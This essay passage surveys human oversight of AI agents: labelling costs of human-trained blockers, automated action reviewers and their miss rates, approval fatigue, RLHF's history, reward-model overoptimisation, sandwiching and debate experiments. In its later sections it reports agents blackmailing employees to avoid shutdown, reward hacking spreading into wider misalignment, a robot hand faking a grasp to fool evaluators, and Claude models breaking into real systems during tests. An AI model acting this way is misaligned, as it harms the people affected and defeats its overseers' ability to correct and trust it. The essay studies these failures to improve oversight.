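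The same problem appeared during the Space Invaders session. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after a person blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and avoided the penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the Blocker would have had no examples of the agent shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours if they had waited for the agent to reach those barriers. They solved the problem by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

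### Checking "at least a year"

Saunders and colleagues also considered a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which a catastrophe might be walking off a ledge. They thought the algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They gave no time per frame for this estimate, but they had measured 0.8 seconds per frame in Pong and considered 0.1 seconds the limit of human speed.

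| Seconds per frame | Watching without a break | Watching 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 10.7 years |
| 0.1 | 116 days | 1.3 years |

The claim is right at the measured speed. At the fastest possible speed, it is right for one person working full-time but wrong for a rota of people watching day and night. With round-the-clock watching, the claim holds only if each frame takes more than about 0.3 seconds. The estimate also depends on the figure of 100 million frames, which reflects how slowly the agents of 2017 explored, and on the assumption that a person must watch every frame. That assumption is reasonable here because some ledges appear only late in training, and a Blocker trained without examples of a danger can't safely take over before the agent reaches it.

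An estimate of human labour should also state whether it counts frames, decisions or whole tasks, because these units are easy to confuse. In a short version of *Trial without Error* published the next year, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) reported that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours and that, at this rate, supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. But 5 million is 125 times 40,000, so the total should be 125 × 4 = 500 hours. The 125-hour figure would be right if each labelled frame stood for four frames of play, which is possible because this agent chose an action only once every four frames.

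### The same calculation for a present-day agent

Suppose developers want to train a Blocker in the same way for an agent that does office work on a company's computers. To check an action, a person has to read a command and work out what it would do, so assume each check takes 30 seconds. Assume also that one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, and that the Blocker needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions because the dangers are much more varied than in Pong. All three inputs are invented. Labelling would take 30 × 100,000 × 1,000 = 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years without a break.

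The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold, which makes it worth looking for real values. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about 8 seconds per action. For *ρ*, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, of which an automated reviewer denied seven. Counting each denial as a catastrophe gives a *ρ* of about 1,400.

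| Case | *t* (seconds) | *ρ* | *N* | Labelling without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, careful agent | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| Office agent, invented inputs | 30 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 95 years |
| Coding agent, *t* and *ρ* from the two studies | 8 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 130 days |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 250, mostly because of *ρ*. The labour needed to block real catastrophes probably lies between them. Many of the denied actions would have done limited harm, so catastrophic ones are rarer than one in 1,400. Eight seconds was also too short for Yan's participants to judge the actions well. A company could afford 130 days of labelling, but 95 years would rule the method out. An author who uses this formula should give a range and say which input is least certain.

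### What became of the proposed remedies

Saunders and colleagues ended with six ways to reduce the cost:

- build Blockers that learn from fewer catastrophes, which lowers *N*
- build agents that learn from fewer observations, so that the person waits less time for every danger to appear
- seek out catastrophes deliberately, which lowers *ρ*
- call the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar
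- have people explain why an action is catastrophic, so that each label teaches the Blocker more
- use model-based agents, which could predict that an action is harmful without trying it

They warned that fast-learning agents can also increase the human labour required, because these agents soon stop making the mistakes needed to train the Blocker.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) followed up directly on the 2017 paper. Its agent first learned to predict the effects of its actions, then used those predictions to plan. On the island gridworld, a Blocker trained on 1,000 human-labelled steps from this agent agreed with the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on a model-free agent. With Blockers in place, catastrophes during training fell from 54 to 7 on one small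 grid and from 157 to 22 on the island. The labels were more useful with this agent, but some catastrophes still occurred even on these simple grids.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) applied the model-based idea to a three-dimensional arena where an agent collects apples and may fall off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers used the recordings to train a simulator. Two contractors then spent 10 hours in total rating clips from the simulator, including clips of dangerous behaviour that never took place in the arena. Training the agent this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining ones were the contractors' own mistakes. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average.

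The contractors produced about 10 million frames, so their exploration took less than 0.06 seconds of labour per frame. This is below the 0.1-second limit in the 2017 paper because the contractors played the game instead of judging each frame. The saving depends on people who already know how to explore safely, as they do in an arena with a visible edge. There may be no such people for a task that nobody has done before.

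*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports the most impressive numbers for seeking out catastrophes. One of its agents controlled a simulated humanoid that fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. To find these rare falls, the researchers trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and then tested the final agent in the starting positions the predictor rated most dangerous. It typically took 33 episodes to find a fall, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. In a driving simulator, the improvement was 198-fold. Even that smaller improvement would cut the careful Pong agent's 110 days to about 13 hours.

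That saving would require the final agent to fail in similar ways to its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues say their method is insufficient otherwise. The early Road Runner Blocker failed in such a case, because the agent learned to die at the top of the screen only after millions of frames. The search also has to take place where failures do no harm, such as in a simulator.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, tried calling the person only in unfamiliar places. Their gridworld agent looked at the four cells around it and was less likely to ask for help the more often it had already asked in the same surroundings. With standard reinforcement learning, the agent died about 2,300 times before it learned the best route across the island. A cautious version that could ask for guidance died 0.6 times on average and asked 49 questions. A less cautious version asked 25 questions and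 died 15 times, so most of its deaths could be prevented by asking about two dozen more questions.

However, the answers in that experiment came from a program that was always right. The agent could also recognise unfamiliar surroundings by counting, which works with four cells but not with a company's computer network. Saunders and colleagues had pointed out that a system that calls the person must never miss a new kind of danger. Recognising novelty this reliably may be as hard as recognising the danger itself.

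Research on physical robots has also moved towards reducing the human's work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most earlier systems relied on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* has a second learning agent decide when and how to intervene, and keeps the human as a backstop. This reduces the work of intervening, but somebody still has to watch the robot to catch whatever the second agent misses.

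### Blockers that read instructions

Language models have changed the first remedy most. A Blocker can now be a language model that follows written rules, so it doesn't need hundreds of labelled catastrophes to get started. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent. This Blocker has more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion or sending private data to an outside service. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

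In this design, *N* is close to zero for training but not for testing, because developers still need real dangerous actions to measure how many the Blocker misses. Anthropic had only 52, since Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. The Blocker missed 17% of these, but with so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even if the Blocker caught all of 300 examples, its true miss rate could still be 1%.

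The fast first stage of Anthropic's system, used on its own, missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reduced these false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Saunders and colleagues had made the opposite choice, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. Anthropic's choice makes sense for a product that people would otherwise switch off, but not for a task on which one miss is unacceptable. Anthropic says the system doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

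Trębacz and colleagues found the same shortage of dangerous examples in OpenAI's own traffic, so they tested their reviewer partly on synthetic ones. It caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of planted-instruction attacks of the main types. Researchers who use synthetic examples don't have to wait for dangerous situations to occur, because every example can be dangerous. But these examples include only dangers that somebody thought of, so the reviewer may do worse on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions.

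### Human approval of agents' actions

Many developers still use the 2017 scheme without the Blocker. Their agents ask a person to approve each risky action, and no classifier ever takes over. This can take quite little human time. In OpenAI's sample, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have needed approval because they went outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it may act freely. At 8 seconds each, reviewing them would take about an hour and a half. The larger problem is that people approve most of the dangerous actions they see.

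Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is little evidence of careless review. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

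Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so engineers responsible for a live system might do better. Yan's independent study also found that human approval gave poor protection, though the result was less extreme. Seven of the 18 actions in that study went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60% of the time. In another group, a model approved some actions itself and sent the others to the person. It correctly sent all seven, but people then approved them 46% of the time.

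Some failures come from the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through without a prompt, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified approval fatigue, the habit of approving without looking, as a core vulnerability.

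Asking people less often might therefore be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw every one of 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%, the share fell to 22%. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, which supports the assumption, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer requests would probably help real reviewers less than they helped the simulated one.

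Rules that people set in advance have not solved the problem either. Yan let a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they blocked less than the people who approved each action individually. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests making mistakes reversible so that a person doesn't have to catch every one beforehand. This is sensible for files and code, but it doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo.

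These error rates also raise the labour estimate, because the 2017 formula assumes that the person recognises every catastrophe. If the person recognises only a share *c*, collecting *N* correctly labelled catastrophes takes *C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N* / *c*. With Anthropic's 13.6%, this takes more than seven times as long, and the unrecognised catastrophes enter the training data labelled "safe". In Road Runner, the researchers could find such mistakes by looking through 20,000 frames again, but a reviewer who didn't understand a command the first time may not notice the mistake on a second look.

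## Check the prediction against history: learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2026

Saunders and colleagues calculated that their Blocker would need too much human labour on harder tasks. Also in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips of the agents playing (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). By contrast, their method needed little human time. It became the standard form of RLHF, and according to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used variants of it. Few safety techniques are now used on tasks so different from the toy tasks they were first tested on, so RLHF is a good case for checking how much a toy result predicts.

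### How the 2017 method works

The method suits tasks such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a formula. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning makes the actions with high predicted reward more likely.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
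3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then learns from its updated predictions.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, but the person only ever chooses between clips. A formula connects the two. If *R₁* is the total predicted reward for the first clip and *R₂* the total for the second, then

*P*(first clip preferred) = exp(*R₁*) / (exp(*R₁*) + exp(*R₂*)).

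Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for the first clip raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the choice is obvious. They also trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which those outputs differed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

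### What a few hours of feedback achieved

The researchers hid the real score and used it only to check what the agents had learned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat a standard one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, it never learned to beat the first level. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

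Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours in total per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. Almost every comparison gives the reward model useful training data, whereas most labels for a Blocker are for safe actions.

A small amount of human feedback can teach ordinary preferences, but not prevent rare disasters. At about 15 actions a second, a catastrophe that happened once in 100,000 actions would appear in only two or three of the 11,000 clips, whereas even the Pong Blocker had 120 catastrophes to learn from.

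The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers there also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, which produced a much less elegant one.

### From video clips to instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same procedure to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared two summaries instead of two clips, and the reward model gave one score to each whole summary. The formula for the preference probability didn't change. The main addition was a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the system would not write text very different from the text the reward model was trained on.

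People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained with feedback about 65% of the time. That larger model, trained only on Reddit posts, also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news.

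Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of human labelling. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, more than 20 times as long as a comparison of Atari clips. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

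*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach from one task to almost anything a customer might type. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs from OpenAI's models, and the ranking data included about 33,000 prompts. The resulting system was called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

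Each judgement had become much more expensive, but the reinforcement learning still used less than 2% of the computing that went into training GPT-3.

Some people dispute how much of ChatGPT's later success was due to RLHF. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that training on good dialogues without RLHF would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence of RLHF's effect than ChatGPT's success is. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a baseline that only imitated the contractors' example answers. RLHF therefore improved substantially on imitation alone, at least in labellers' judgment, but this doesn't show how much it contributed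 to ChatGPT's popularity.

RLHF is still widely used. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list it among the leading ways to adjust a trained model, along with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and methods in which an AI rates the outputs.

### What the early papers did not test

The move from Atari to chatbots made the tasks much more varied, but they still lacked most of the other features that distinguish critical tasks from toy ones. Stiennon and colleagues said that the facts their models made up were fairly low-risk and easy to spot. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge. This was a sensible way to keep out bad labels, but it meant the data contained little information about work the labellers could not understand.

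InstructGPT did follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, both of which were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because people cannot supervise every task. But they gave only examples and did not measure how often the model followed such instructions. They also let the model follow harmful instructions, and when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

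What people compared also changed, though less obviously. In 2017 they compared clips of agents acting in an environment, and later they compared summaries and answers, which were single pieces of text. Developers then returned to agents by giving language models tools, but much of the feedback was still about text.

### People reward what looks right

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the picture, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which fixed the problem. The fix was easy because the researchers could see that the hand was empty and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

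Finding an equivalent of the white lines is much harder for a long report or a large program. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better RLHF could fix from those that need a different method. Careless labelling is in the first group. The second includes people's inability to judge difficult work and the possibility that a system will mislead them. In one study the paper cites, evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time.

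Casper and colleagues admit that the groups aren't sharply separated. If a second model points out errors to the labeller, for example, it isn't obvious whether the result is improved RLHF or something else. For a critical task, that classification matters less than whether the labeller can tell good work from bad.

Labellers can also teach a model habits that nobody wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to reward humility about what the model knew, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that there was no clear answer and then offered several theories, some from unnamed experts. The answer was cautious but accepted the absurd premise. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias towards length. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, their larger reward model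 scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

### Optimising the reward model too far

Even if people judge perfectly, a reward model trained on their choices will have errors, and a system trained against it will tend to find them. This happened in Pong in 2017 when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model had learned that losing points was bad but not that scoring was good, and some agents kept the ball in play indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem with summaries. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with much more, the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

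Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model. They needed far too many judgements to pay people for them, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

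The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n*: the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the reward model. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the outputs from the original ones using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the gain in the gold score is

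*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* sets how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
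|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers would give a worse result than choosing among 10. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so it would not reveal the decline. The curve for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), also rises and then falls.

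Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that *β* falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger, so a developer could use small reward models to estimate how far it is safe to optimise against a bigger one. The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one, but the study tested only two sizes.

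One of their examples shows both the problem and a weakness of the experiment. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado. Its own score for the choice had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Scores on a single question are noisy, but here the gold model, the experiment's measure of "true" quality, scored a wrong answer above the right one. The curves show how far a reward model departs from its labels, but they leave out the further gap between the labels and what people want.

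Collecting new feedback during training helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same total distance into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score rises by *βd* ln *k*. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape from round to round, which they did not test. The calculation fits what happened in Pong, where the agents went wrong because nobody compared clips of their later behaviour.

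Later work confirmed the general pattern and extended it to methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either, and might have made it worse.

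Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*, and the allowed KL divergence, *K*. It grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

If the number of comparisons limits the gain, going from a thousand to a million doubles ln *M* and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If *K* limits the gain, more comparisons don't help. The formula fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to make RLHF safe by buying more labels, since each further improvement requires many times more labels than the last.

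All of these curves describe systems that exploit a reward model's errors unintentionally. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once a system is capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The formula's success up to 60,000 answers is therefore good evidence that it will hold under more optimisation of the same kind, but weak evidence that it will hold for a more capable system.

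### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agents

RLHF usually trains on comparisons between two text responses to one short prompt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that training on such comparisons has the same weakness as testing with a questionnaire. Developers who train only the language model have to hope that its good behaviour continues when someone adds a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a running account of its surroundings.

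There is evidence that safety training that works in chat often fails when models act as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even when no one tried to bypass their training. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents that use a web browser. Lynch and colleagues found that agents built on models from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, although the users had asked for nothing harmful. The highest rate observed was 96% of runs, which was not typical.

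These studies show that chat-trained models can misbehave as agents, but they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, comes closer to doing so. It found that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model became aligned in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that RLHF had fixed it.

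In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's production systems and found some of it. But they agreed with a reader that the low rates of misalignment and fairly wide error bars made it hard to say much about one of the remedies they tried. So it is still uncertain how strongly reward hacking leads to wider misalignment in other training set-ups.

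The gap between tests and agents has also had consequences outside the laboratory. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a setup mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic said in its September assessment that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. These models were trained with much more than RLHF, so the incidents are not a clean test of it. Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents had decreased across its models over time, and suspects newer training environments are the reason.

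An obvious response is to compare behaviour again, as in 2017, by having people choose between two runs of an agent. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, collecting as many as Stiennon and colleagues did would take about 21,600 hours, or a little over ten years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could easily pay for that. Judging the runs correctly is harder, because a harmful step may look ordinary among hundreds of others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this kind of training but doubt that it will be enough, since outside companies can put the same model into scaffolds that its developer has never seen.

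### Two readings of the record

On the favourable reading, the toy experiments predicted a great deal. The loop of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning moved from Atari to chatbots with few changes, and the preference formula stayed the same. The labour stayed affordable, as the 2017 cost figures had suggested. Even the main failures had appeared in small experiments, where the robot hand fooled its evaluators and the Pong agents exploited a reward model that had stopped learning. Someone who took those two failures seriously in 2017 would not have been surprised by later problems such as confident wrong answers and over-optimised summaries.

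On a less favourable reading, the experiments predicted that RLHF would be useful, but not that it would be safe. Nearly all the successes are averages, such as a game score or the share of comparisons a model wins. A model can win 85% of comparisons and still do something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, and none of the early papers tried to measure such a rate. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is not a complete framework for developing safe AI and needs other safeguards. Ouyang and colleagues said much the same of their own work, and noted that it did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

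The second reading is more relevant to critical tasks, but it understates the value of the toy experiments. They showed how the method could fail, which is very useful for deciding what to test next. They could not show how often it would fail on harder work, or that good behaviour in chat would not carry over to agents, because such chatbots and agents did not exist yet.

RLHF is also a favourable case, since people study its history because it succeeded. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that he had expected debate and related methods to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He was right about the cost of human feedback, which he and his colleagues had measured, but he misjudged how capable a model had to be before a technique would work, and nobody could measure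 that in 2017.

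## Measure oversight as the overseen system grows stronger

Researchers can replace some of the guesswork about capability, such as Christiano's about debate, by testing a technique on models ranging from weak to strong and seeing how the result changes. To test oversight of work that the supervisor can't judge, they also need ground truth. They usually get it by choosing a task that is too hard for the supervisor but not for everyone.

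### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts can't do the task reliably or judge the model's attempts at it. The experts can do both, but they stay out of the experiment until the end. In Cotra's example, a language model has read more medical research than any one doctor, along with much outdated and mistaken writing. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only good medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

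In the full design, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and the experts check whether the non-experts were right only after that. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that pass this check on the first attempt, because on a real task there will be no experts to correct mistakes.

Their own experiment, in 2022, was much simpler. Hired participants answered multiple-choice questions, first while chatting with a language model and then without it. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams, many in specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text.

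| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the best result from the model alone by about ten points on both tasks. But each figure for people comes from only four participants and 100 questions. Each task originally had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues removed one from each group for doing too well alone. The one removed from the MMLU group scored 84% without help. The removals are defensible because the design requires people who lack something the model has, but they also make it harder to see cases in which the model's help is useless.

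An answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A supervisor on a critical task would not get this feedback.

The confident mistakes are the most worrying result. The group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

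### Where the improvement came from

Bowman and colleagues' participants described cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option in a separate conversation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would fit the MMLU results, where participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra exchanges may not have lowered accuracy.

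A rough calculation shows that this strategy would have been enough to produce the experiment's results. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%. If they instead copy the answers they don't know from a model that is right 57% of the time, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. Both figures match the experiment almost exactly. The assumptions are crude, since the model probably does worse on questions that the person finds hard. Still, the person in this example improves without the skill scalable oversight needs, which is catching the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

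This strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would reach about 97%, only two percentage points better than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own. In the first, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

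How much people trust an AI assistant also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used an AI assistant to check facts. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

Researchers still use the sandwich design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where a user who can neither fully specify nor check the result guides a model, and an expert only evaluates the output. Any such experiment should compare the technique with simply accepting the model's answers, as Recchia and colleagues recommend. If accepting the answers works just as well, the technique has not helped anyone supervise the model.

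### Debate with human and AI judges

Debate might help more than a conversation with a single model, because a second model, arguing the other side, can point out the first one's mistakes. Recent experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reading a debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while talking to a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3.

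*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and a single adviser again didn't help. Chance was 50% because there were two options, so most of the improvement only brought judges from below chance up to chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. When the researchers asked judges about a related point instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave *p* = 1.0, so this is no evidence that what judges learned from the debate carried over.

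The AI judges in that study had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also critiqued it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, with equal weight given to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

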